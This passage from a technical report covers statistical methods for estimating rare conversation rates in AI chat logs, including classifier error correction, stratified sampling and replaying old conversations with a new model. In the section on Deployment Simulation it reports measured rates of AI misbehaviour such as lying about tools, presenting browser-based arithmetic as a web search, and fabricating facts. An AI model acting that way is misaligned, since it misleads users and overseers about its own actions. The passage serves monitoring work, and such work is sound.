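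Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the flagged share in the large sample and subtracts the average difference between the classifier's labels and the human labels in the calibration set, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. If the classifier flags 0.29% of a calibration set where people find 0.10%, the method subtracts 0.19 percentage points. A tuned version gives the classifier's labels less influence when they are unreliable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned method has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, provided the calibration set is a random sample of the traffic.

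The following table uses their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues to compare what each method achieves with 10,000 human labels in the example. The methods that use a classifier also use its labels for a million conversations.

| Use of 10,000 human labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.051 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.046 |
| People label a random sample, with no classifier | 0.032 |
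| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.027 |

Two of the three methods that use the classifier do worse than ignoring it. This fits the analysis by Lee and colleagues, who found that the Rogan–Gladen correction compares most favorably with using human labels alone when the true rate is near one half. They also tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. Still, correcting the classifier's figure is much better than leaving it uncorrected here, because the uncorrected figure is 0.19 points too high however many conversations the classifier reads.

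### Where the calibration set comes from

A random calibration set of 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten real cases, so developers have good reason to add more. Adding them biases prediction-powered inference unless the developer reweights the set. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased whenever the share of positives in the calibration set differed from the share in the test data, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed accurate. However, the correction assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both datasets.

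That assumption fails if the calibration set has too many hard cases. A thriller about a suicide is more likely to cause a false alarm than a recipe request, so a set full of thrillers would make specificity look too low and lower the corrected rate.

On one Pinterest policy, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. The single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the acceptable items in the test set. At that error rate, if 0.1% of ordinary traffic were violations, false alarms would outnumber real violations by about 19 to 1. The test set presumably contained many borderline items, so its error rates would be a poor guide to ordinary content. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating error rates on items sampled the same way as the main sample.

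Human labels are also an imperfect standard. If reviewers wrongly count one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as a real case, they will report a rate of about 0.2% when the true rate is 0.1%, and collecting more labels from the same reviewers won't correct this error. A second review of every flagged conversation would remove many of these mistakes with little extra work, because few conversations are flagged.

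Reusing old error rates is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used two language models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Both graders were much more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference between them, although the true difference was positive. A developer who compares two months or two languages without checking the classifier separately on each could get the direction of a difference wrong in the same way.

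Fiedler recommends reporting $Se + Sp - 1$ to show whether a corrected estimate is reliable. A low value is a useful warning, but the classifier in the running calculation scores 0.898 and still estimates a 0.1% rate poorly. For rare situations, developers should also compare the false positive rate with the rate they are trying to measure.

### When the sample contains few cases or none

Even with perfect classification, a sample may be too small to contain any cases of a rare situation. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of finding no cases in $n$ independent draws is $(1-r)^n$. This chance is 5% when $r \approx 3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. So if a developer finds no cases in 100,000 messages, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 0.003%. If the classifier catches only half of the real cases, the limit doubles to about 0.006%.

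Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic to note that a sample of about 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one event if the true rate is about 0.003%. They also describe their estimates as reaching down to 0.001%, or a single event in the sample. That seems optimistic, because more than a third of such samples would contain no events at a true rate of 0.001%, and a single observed event is compatible with true rates from about 0.00003% to 0.0056%.

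Recognising a new problem takes more than one example, so Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. With about 700,000 sampled items, their detection threshold was 0.00286%. The rule of three gives nearly the same threshold with 100,000 items, so the stricter requirement needed about seven times as much data.

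The rule also assumes independent draws. Thirty messages from one person in crisis give much less information about how common crises are than thirty messages from thirty people. The simplest solution is to take one message per user, which changes the unit from messages to users. Another is to resample whole users when calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole scientific papers 10,000 times and recalculates the corrected rate each time.

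A situation that never appears in the sample should still get a weight above zero. Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count and one to the sample size, so no cases in 100,000 becomes 0.0005%. This adjustment is a convention, and the upper limit is six times as high.

In the running example, dangerous biology comes up 10 times per 100,000 conversations. A developer who found ten cases in a sample of 100,000 would have a 95% interval of about 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000. With the same severities and other rates as before, the situation would get from about 6,200 to 8,600 of the 10,000 labels. Classifier errors could distort the allocation more than sampling error. With 90% sensitivity and one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary conversations, the classifier would flag about 109 conversations per 100,000, and a developer who used that rate uncorrected would give the situation about 9,700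 labels.

### Checking more of the likely cases

People labeling a random sample spend nearly all their time on conversations that obviously don't involve the situation. Stratified sampling divides the conversations into groups, or strata, by the classifier's score, and has people check a larger share of the high-scoring ones. The developer corrects the bias from this uneven sampling by weighting each case by one divided by its probability of selection, so a case from a group where people checked one conversation in ten counts as ten cases.

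The table applies this to the earlier example of a million conversations with 1,000 real cases. The first group contains the conversations the classifier flagged, with the count rounded to 2,900. The split of the unflagged conversations is invented.

| Classifier score | Conversations | Real cases | Checked by people | Weight of each case found | Cases found on average | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
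| Above the threshold | 2,900 | 900 | 2,900 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Just below it | 47,100 | 80 | 4,710 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Far below it | 950,000 | 20 | 2,375 | 400 | 0.05 | 20 |

This method takes 9,985 human labels and has a standard error of about 0.010 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 100,000 labels to match that. The labelers also find about 908 real cases, compared with ten in a random sample of the same size, so the developer gets many more examples for training or for estimating the failure rate.

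The estimate is least reliable for the lowest-scoring group. In about 19 surveys out of 20, people will find no cases there, and the total estimate will be around 980. In the remaining survey, they will probably find one case, which raises the estimate by 400. The average over many surveys is right, but a developer runs only one. If people find no cases among the 2,375 low-scoring conversations, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 1,200 cases in that group. The overall rate could then be as high as about 0.22%, a looser limit than the 0.18% from a simple random sample with ten cases. The small standard error is therefore trustworthy only if the classifier rarely gives a real case a very low score.

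It is better to move some labels to the lowest-scoring group, to find out what the classifier misses, than to confirm every flag. If reviewers checked 500 of the flagged conversations instead of all 2,900, they could check twice as many low-scoring ones. That would halve the upper limit for the lowest group to about 600 cases and leave the standard error about the same.

Pinterest's system uses a continuous version of this method. Each item's chance of selection depends on its view count multiplied by a risk score from a separate model, and the final estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by that chance. A small minimum weight ensures that every item can be selected, and items without a score get a typical one. Otherwise new content might never enter the sample, and reweighting could not correct for its absence. Compared with sampling by views alone, the system increased the share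 of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times across three policies.

Making the sample depend too strongly on the score makes the estimate less precise. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the sample by the score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected had enormous weights and dominated the estimate. When the team made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but the interval widened by up to 63%. An outdated risk model therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the final labels are correct.

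At Pinterest a language model supplies those final labels, so the false positive problem remains. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of topics caused more of the daily variation than sampling error did. When the estimated rate rises suddenly, the system relabels the same items, and experts review the positives that influenced the estimate most before the team accepts that the rate has gone up.

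## Projecting logged rates forward as use changes

A rate from the logs describes the weeks in which users sent the messages, but the weight based on it applies to a later period, usually with a newer model and partly different users. Projecting the rate forward means assuming that something stays the same, or that everything does if last month's rate is used unchanged.

### How much use has changed

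In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) measured how use of ChatGPT's consumer plans changed over a year. They had a language model classify a random sample of messages as likely or unlikely to be part of paid work, then multiplied the total number of messages by the resulting shares.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |
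| Related to work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |

The number of work messages grew to 3.4 times its earlier level, while their share of all messages fell by over two fifths. If a situation comes up in a constant fraction of work messages and nowhere else, and the model fails in it at the same rate as before, its frequency weight should fall by the same proportion as the share, even though users now meet 3.4 times as many failures. A developer needs the share to divide a fixed number of labels, and also needs the count to decide whether the whole labelling budget is still large enough.

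A share can change because new users behave differently or because existing users change their habits. Both happened here, but Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fall in the work share mainly to existing users. People who had joined by the middle of 2024 moved towards personal use at almost the same rate as ChatGPT's users as a whole. A developer therefore could not have forecast the mix reliably by measuring each group of users once and predicting how many people would join, because that method assumes each group keeps its habits.

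Newer data support this. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than they did at first, and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The second figure is cumulative, so it can only rise, and it doesn't mean that people do twice as many distinct tasks in a given week. A rate measured when many users are new will therefore describe those users less well six months later.

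Chatterji and colleagues also found that topics shifted in the year from July 2024. Writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, while practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, stayed at about 29%. Technical help fell from 12% to around 5%, possibly because programmers had moved to coding tools that use the models through the API. If so, its share fell in the consumer chats the team counted but not in OpenAI's traffic as a whole. Images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features. The share then dropped but stayed well above its old level, so a rate measured in April would have been too high for the summer, and a rate measured in February would have been too low.

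### Changes that come from the method

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), part of its regular Signals series, was updated on 26 October and covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. Search Engine Journal reports that in this release writing fell from 34.1% of messages at the start of the period to 21.4% at the end. Writing's share also fell in the 2025 paper.

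The two sources show very different growth over the same year for "seeking information", which covers looking up facts, products and recipes. In the paper, the share rises from 14% to 24%. In Signals, it rises only from 16.7% in July 2024 to 18.3% in June 2025. Yet Search Engine Journal reports that both used the same classifier prompts, as OpenAI had already stated in the data dictionary for the first version of Signals.

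The gap is too large to be due to chance. That first version used 100,000 messages a month, so the margin of error on a share near 18% is about a quarter of a percentage point. OpenAI also adds random noise to protect privacy, but by the formulas in the dictionary, this changes each monthly count by only a few messages.

Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations at random and took one message from each, while Signals samples messages. People who look something up probably leave quickly, so drawing by conversation should give lookups extra weight. That would explain why the paper's figure is higher in mid-2025, but in July 2024 it is lower. Sampling could explain both gaps only if conversation length changed a lot in between. The populations also differ. The paper excludes people who gave an age under 18, while Signals includes only those who gave an age of 18 or over, so only the paper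 counts people who never gave an age. Search Engine Journal found no explanation from OpenAI, and the cause of the gaps remains unknown.

A developer who joined two such series could mistake a difference in method for a trend. The paper puts work at 27% of messages in June 2025, and *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports 32.2% from Signals for September 2026. The apparent rise of five points may come entirely from the change of method, since work's share within Signals fell from an initial 51.6%.

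Before switching to a new classifier, sample or definition, a developer can run the old and new methods on the same month and record the ratio between their results. Storing the version with every rate also helps, because each new release of Signals has revised earlier months.

### What extending the 2025 trend would have predicted

The table shows two ways someone preparing weights in the summer of 2025 could have extended the past year's trend to September 2026. Each month, a straight line adds the same number of percentage points, and a constant ratio multiplies the share by the same factor. "No change" keeps the mid-2025 figure.

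| Share of messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Straight line | Constant ratio | No change | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (Signals) | 34.1% | 25.7% | 14.2% | 17.5% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information (Signals) | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.5% | 20.7% | 18.3% | 20.2% |
| Writing (2025 paper) | 36% | 24% | 10% | 15% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information (2025 paper) | 14% | 24% | 36% | 45% | 24% | 20.2% |
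| Work (2025 paper) | 47% | 27% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 32.2% |

The Signals rows are the fair test because the forecast and the outcome come from the same series. The straight-line forecast was almost exactly right for seeking information. For writing, it was off by 7.2 points because the decline slowed, while assuming no change was off by 4.3. The forecasts from the 2025 paper were much less accurate. A straight line would have predicted that work would almost disappear from ChatGPT, and assuming no change was more accurate than both kinds of trend in all three rows. Some of those misses come from the difference between the series, but a developer in 2025 who had only the paper would have made the same mistake.

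Forecasters often damp a trend, meaning they assume it will weaken. Carrying forward half of the straight-line change would have given 20.0% for writing and 19.4% for seeking information, each within 1.5 percentage points of the outcome. But it's easy to choose one half with hindsight, and two topics on one product can't show that it's the right fraction elsewhere.

None of the forecasts for writing missed by much more than a factor of two, an error that would hardly matter in the running example. But forecasts for the situations with the highest severities may not be as accurate. Published series don't include dangerous biology, and the decline in writing doesn't indicate whether requests about it are becoming more or less common.

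### Replaying old conversations with a new model

When a developer replaces the model, the failure rates change along with the use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the method behind the counts of bad replies described earlier, forecasts the combined result. Williams and colleagues keep the old inputs, let the new model answer them, and count the bad replies. In five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent traffic. For each one they keep the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and delete what followed.
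2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions, and counts. The share of bad replies of each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders run on real traffic from the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

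The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, continuing for several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered its forecasts in advance, on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made some of its final forecasts after the release. It made its predictions for the earlier models in retrospect.

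OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the estimate for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 7. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, but could do so only for banned content such as hate or sexual material. Across three releases, 13 rates of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where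 no model had failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change and the team scored that as wrong. The simulation's advantage was smaller on the other ten changes, where it got nine right and Challenging Prompts got seven.

By the score the team had registered, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better on average than the simplest forecast, which was that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. The table shows bad replies per 100,000 for five of the 20 categories.

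| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, an increase that the old rate alone did not indicate. Its forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. That forecast was 21 times too low, while the old rate would have been only about three times too low.

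Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed more. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, the no-change forecast is wrong by construction in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories will fall into it. A developer can only go by the change the simulation predicts. It predicted a change from the GPT-5.2 rate by a factor of 1.5 or more in eight categories, and was closer than the old rate in four of them and further off in the other four. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate a category but a weak one for changing its weight immediately.

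### How much of the error came from changed use

The simulation can be wrong because the new model's users send different messages from the ones replayed, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error with one extra run, which is the most useful part of their work for projecting a frequency weight.

They write $5.4 \rightarrow 5.2$ for GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, which is the forecast. In the extra run, $5.4 \rightarrow 5.4$, GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic after release. With $r$ for the rate of a given kind of bad reply, the ratio of forecast to outcome splits into two factors:

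$$\frac{r(5.4 \rightarrow 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \rightarrow 5.2)}{r(5.4 \rightarrow 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \rightarrow 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prefix error. Its numerator and denominator use the same model and simulated setting, and differ only in their prefixes. The second factor is the environment error. Its prefixes come from the same traffic, but one set of replies comes from the simulation and the other from the real product.

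The largest prefix error in any category was a factor of about 2.5, which would have been the worst error for GPT-5.4 if the simulated environment had been perfect. The very large errors came mostly from the environment. For calculator hacking, the full error was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

Since the factors multiply, they can also cancel. If changed prefixes double the forecast and a poor environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right, and a developer who checked only the final number would trust a method with two faults. The extra run reveals such cases and takes little effort once the new model is in use.

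OpenAI suspects that most of the environment error arose because the simulation produced replies through different software from the real product, a mismatch it has since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate, because the result of a search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a second language model simulated the tools. It had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. With these aids, the simulated sessions were hard to distinguish from real ones. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

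The factor of 2.5 is encouraging for frequency weights because it distorts the allocation noticeably but much less than a tenfold error. If dangerous biology comes up 10 times per 100,000 conversations, an estimate off by up to that factor lies between 4 and 25, and the situation gets between about 5,760 and 8,950 of the 10,000 labels instead of 7,723. The tenfold error cut the allocation to about 2,530.

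However, 2.5 is the largest of 20 values from one change of model, which is not enough to establish a general limit. The replayed conversations dated from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 and the outcomes from 12 to 26 March, a gap of between six weeks and three and a half months. GPT-5.4 was also closely related to GPT-5.2 and used in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

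Nor does the figure measure situation rates directly. Write $r_s$ for the old rate of situation $s$, $r'_s$ for the new one, and $f_s$ for the new model's failure rate there. The prefix error is then

$$\frac{\sum_s r_s f_s}{\sum_s r'_s f_s}$$

A situation in which the model never fails adds nothing to either sum, so its rate could have grown tenfold without affecting the result. Changes may also offset each other, if one situation became more common while another that leads to the same kind of failure became rarer. The prefixes also contain the older model's earlier replies, so some of the difference reflects how GPT-5.2 steered the conversation and would have appeared even if users had not changed. A developer who wants to know how fast situation rates change should classify the users' messages in both periods, as well as the model's replies.

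### Choosing a time window

Developers also have to decide how far back the sample should reach. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get coverage and seasonal variety, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have served them better. They had found that in the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. In the most changeable categories, rates varied more between models, so the biggest jumps came with new models.

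This supports using recent data, but not conclusively. During a deployment, OpenAI changes the instructions its models receive, which can move the rates without any change in use. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week if they were spread evenly. At GPT-5's self-harm rate of 5.6 per 100,000, a typical week would have contained no more than one case. Weekly rates based on such small counts vary a lot even when nothing has changed.

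If the rate is changing, old data bias the estimate, but a short window leaves few cases to count. Suppose a situation now comes up 100 times per 100,000 conversations, this rate has been rising by 5 each month, and the developer wants to estimate next month's rate, which will be 105. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) for windows that end today, with a small and a large monthly sample.

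| Window | Average estimate per 100,000 | Bias | Typical error, 20,000 conversations a month | Typical error, 200,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97.5 | −7.5 | 23 | 10 |
| 3 months | 92.5 | −12.5 | 18 | 13 |
| 6 months | 85 | −20 | 22 | 20 |
| 12 months | 70 | −35 | 35 | 35 |

The best of these windows is three months for the small sample and one month for the large one, so having more data per month favours a shorter window. Rarer situations should have longer windows, provided their rates aren't changing faster than the others. A developer can use different windows for different situations, for example estimating the rate of ordinary tasks from the last month of logs and the rate of signs of acute self-harm risk from the last six months.

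Seasonal changes in use also make rates harder to project. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled, and such requests presumably drop in the school holidays, so rates from July would predict September's poorly. The usual correction multiplies the latest July rate by the ratio of September's rate to July's in the previous year. That works for a mature product, but if a product's non-work share rose by 20 percentage points in a year, the ratio would reflect growth as well as season. At the least, a window should consist of whole weeks, so that it doesn't contain an extra weekend.

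### Reweighting old conversations to match the new mix

Sometimes a developer has labels only for conversations from an earlier period, but has sorted current traffic by topic, language or type of user with a classifier that takes little compute. The old labels may still be usable if the mix of inputs has changed but inputs with the same features are as likely as before to be instances of the situation. This assumption is called covariate shift.

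Each old conversation then gets an importance weight, which is the probability of its features in the new traffic divided by their probability in the old:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The estimated new rate is the average of $w(x_i)\,y_i$ over the $n$ old conversations, where $y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ belongs to the situation and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, suppose the 2024 and 2025 shares of work use also apply to conversations. Suppose too that the developer's old sample of 100,000 contains 100 conversations with signs of acute self-harm risk, 90 of them outside work and 10 at work. Conversations outside work get a weight of 73/53, or about 1.38, and work conversations get 27/47, or about 0.57. The new estimate is 90 × 1.38 + 10 × 0.57, or about 130 per 100,000. In the running example, this would raise the situation's allocation from 772 labels to about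 980.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted conversations count for more than the rest. The effective sample size expresses the loss as the number of equally weighted conversations that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size is about 86,000, a small loss from the original 100,000. The loss grows quickly when the mix changes more. If one kind of user accounted for 0.1% of the old conversations and accounts for 10% of the new ones, each of their old conversations gets a weight of 100, and the effective sample size falls to about 9,250. The estimate for a tenth of the new traffic then depends on 100 old conversations. One case of the situation among them adds 100 per 100,000 to the overall estimate, and if there are none, the estimated rate for that tenth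 of the traffic is zero.

Developers can't tabulate the probabilities for many features at once, but they can train a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones. If the training data contains equal numbers of each and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a conversation with an 80% predicted probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The method's accuracy depends on which features developers choose. If the features included the whole text of a conversation, the assumption would hold, since the same text belongs to the same situation whenever somebody writes it. But almost no long text appears in both periods, so developers have to use coarse features, for which the assumption can easily be false. The split between work and other use is probably too coarse. Users who had been on ChatGPT for a year were doing new things with it, so conversations outside work in 2025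 may differ from those in 2024.

### When the situation itself becomes more common

Label shift is the opposite assumption, that the situation has become more or less common but conversations inside and outside it each look the same as before. This fits when the situation causes the text. For example, if an economic crisis puts more people in acute distress, and they write as people in acute distress did before, a classifier will still recognise the same share of them.

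The classifier's sensitivity and specificity then carry over to the new period, so the developer can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the new flagged share with the old error rates. Take a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. With a true rate of 1%, the classifier flags 1.89% of conversations. Later it flags 2.78%, and the correction gives

$$r = \frac{0.0278 - 0.01}{0.9 + 0.99 - 1} = 0.02$$

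The rate has doubled, but the flagged share grew by less than half because more than half of the original flags were false alarms, and the number of false alarms hardly changed.

With several situations, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix $C$. Each column represents one true situation and lists the shares of its conversations that the classifier assigns to each category. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of true rates and $\mathbf{q}$ is the list of shares of all conversations that the classifier assigns to each category, then $\mathbf{q} = C\mathbf{r}$, and the developer recovers the rates as $\mathbf{r} = C^{-1}\mathbf{q}$. The classifier must be able to distinguish the situations, because if two columns are nearly equal, small errors in $\mathbf{q}$ produce large errors in the two corresponding rates.

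The choice of assumption matters as much as the arithmetic. The next table shows three interpretations of the same rise in the flagged share, from 1.89% to 2.78%. In the second row, the classifier's flag is the only feature used for reweighting. In the third, users are discussing a popular television drama about suicide, and the classifier wrongly flags more of their conversations.

| Assumption | What stays fixed | New rate | Real cases among the flagged |
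|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Sensitivity and specificity | 2.00% | 65% |
| Covariate shift | Share of real cases among flagged and among unflagged conversations | 1.42% | 48% |
| More false alarms only | True rate and sensitivity | 1.00% | 32% |

The flagged share alone can't show whether the rate has doubled, risen by two fifths or stayed the same. People can find out by checking 200 of the newly flagged conversations. The share of real cases they find will have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is enough to tell apart the 65%, 48% and 32% in the last column. A developer should collect those 200 labels before relying on either correction, and should be most suspicious of the label-shift result when the product has just reached a new country or age group, whose members may describe the same distress in different words.

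### Inputs that the old data do not contain

Both corrections reuse old observations, so neither can account for kinds of input missing from the old data. If the model has gained a new tool, for example, some of the new traffic may consist of uses that nobody could have logged before. These uses have their own rate, as does the traffic outside the count.

Reweighting can at best estimate the rate in familiar traffic. For a novel input, $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero, so the importance weight has no finite value and there is no old conversation to apply it to. The estimate leaves these inputs out, and its effective sample size may be high despite the omission. If dangerous biology comes up 10 times per 100,000 in familiar traffic and 1% of the traffic is novel, the old data are compatible with any overall rate from about 10 to about 1,010 per 100,000.

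The confusion-matrix method fails differently, because its matrix has no column for the new use and the calculation therefore assigns the new conversations to the old situations. In the example with a true rate of 1%, suppose a new use makes up 1% of the traffic. It never involves the situation, but the classifier flags 30% of its conversations. The flagged share rises to 2.17%, and the correction gives a rate of 1.32%, although the true rate has fallen slightly, to 0.99%.

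Deployment Simulation has the same limitation, because a new model can reply only to prefixes that people have already written. Williams and colleagues expect that even oversampling risky conversations would not be enough if new abilities bring rare dangers that old prefixes don't elicit. OpenAI lists major product changes, new tools, world events and seasons as reasons past traffic may not match future use, and recommends using the most recent data. Recent data help when use changes gradually, but they contain no examples of people using a tool that hasn't been released yet.

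Once some new traffic exists, the classifier that separates old conversations from new ones can at least identify groups of conversations unlike any in the old logs. If it assigns a group an almost certain probability of being new, the group's importance weights would be enormous. The developer should leave that group out of the correction and estimate it separately, with a range wide enough to reflect the lack of similar conversations in the old logs.

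## Estimating rates without access to the logs

Outside evaluators can't sample a company's logs, and a developer preparing its first product has no logs yet. Both have to use other data to estimate how often situations occur, and each substitute measures something slightly different from what logs would record.

| Substitute | What it counts | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat data | Conversations that users agreed to publish | Old models, short chats, unusual users |
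| Opt-in panels | Conversations from accounts that members linked | Who joins, and what they keep out |
| Surveys | People who report a use | Memory, wording, no record of how often |
| User studies | Conversations on subjects that researchers choose | Artificial frequencies |
| Beta tests | Conversations with an unreleased product | Few testers, early habits |
| Expert forecasts | Opinions about future use | The experts' own experience |

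### Public chat data

WildChat is a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face Spaces, a service that hosts AI applications. In return, users explicitly agreed to let the creators collect their chats and release them without identifying details.

In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll reported on whether outsiders could use WildChat for Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model. They drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models (o3 and four GPT-5 models) write a new final reply to each. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared each model's rate of each misbehaviour with its rate in ChatGPT traffic, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

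The rates estimated from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 using recent private traffic, though for a slightly different set of models. WildChat can therefore be used to roughly separate common failures from rare ones, but 5% of the predictions based on it were off by more than a factor of 11.

The average error was smaller. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an estimate off by that factor would be about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and about 17 or 6 with private data. Estimates made with WildChat also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

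Some figures in the paper by Williams and colleagues differ from those in the blog post by Sheahan and Carroll because the post adds o3 and GPT-5. For misalignment categories such as lying about tools, the average error is a factor of 2.5 in the paper and 3.6 in the post. Outside evaluators usually can't see the models' private reasoning, and without it the error rises to 3.1 in the paper and 4.0 in the post.

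In the six categories closest to agentic use, where a model works through a task with tools, Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The six include fabricating facts, misrepresenting finished work and promising to work in the background. A few very large misses must have pulled up the average, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. The comparison used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic conversations than OpenAI's coding product, so WildChat may be an even poorer guide to the coding product.

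The test compared rates of bad replies rather than rates of situations. But the same model answered both sets of conversations, so much of the error probably comes from differences between the conversations. A reasonable first guess is that WildChat's situation rates differ from ChatGPT's by a factor of two to three, though the rates of situations in which the models seldom fail could be much further off. Williams and colleagues also note that WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations and may predict other companies' models less well.

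Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare Claude.ai's traffic with the public datasets WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models can and will do, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. An evaluator who used LMSYS-Chat-1M to estimate how often abusive requests occur in ordinary Claude traffic would probably overestimate the rate.

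Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in all three, but *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) puts coding help at 4.6% of ChatGPT requests in OpenAI's Signals data. A rate estimated from the same public dataset can therefore be about right for one product and three to five times too high for another.

WildChat conversations are also short, so they contain little evidence about harms that develop over a long exchange. About 67% of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

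### Panels of people who share their chats

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has much newer data, from 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures come from 3.4 million conversations by the 65,689 adults among them. A language model read the user's side of each conversation and chose the conversation's main subject from a list of 28.

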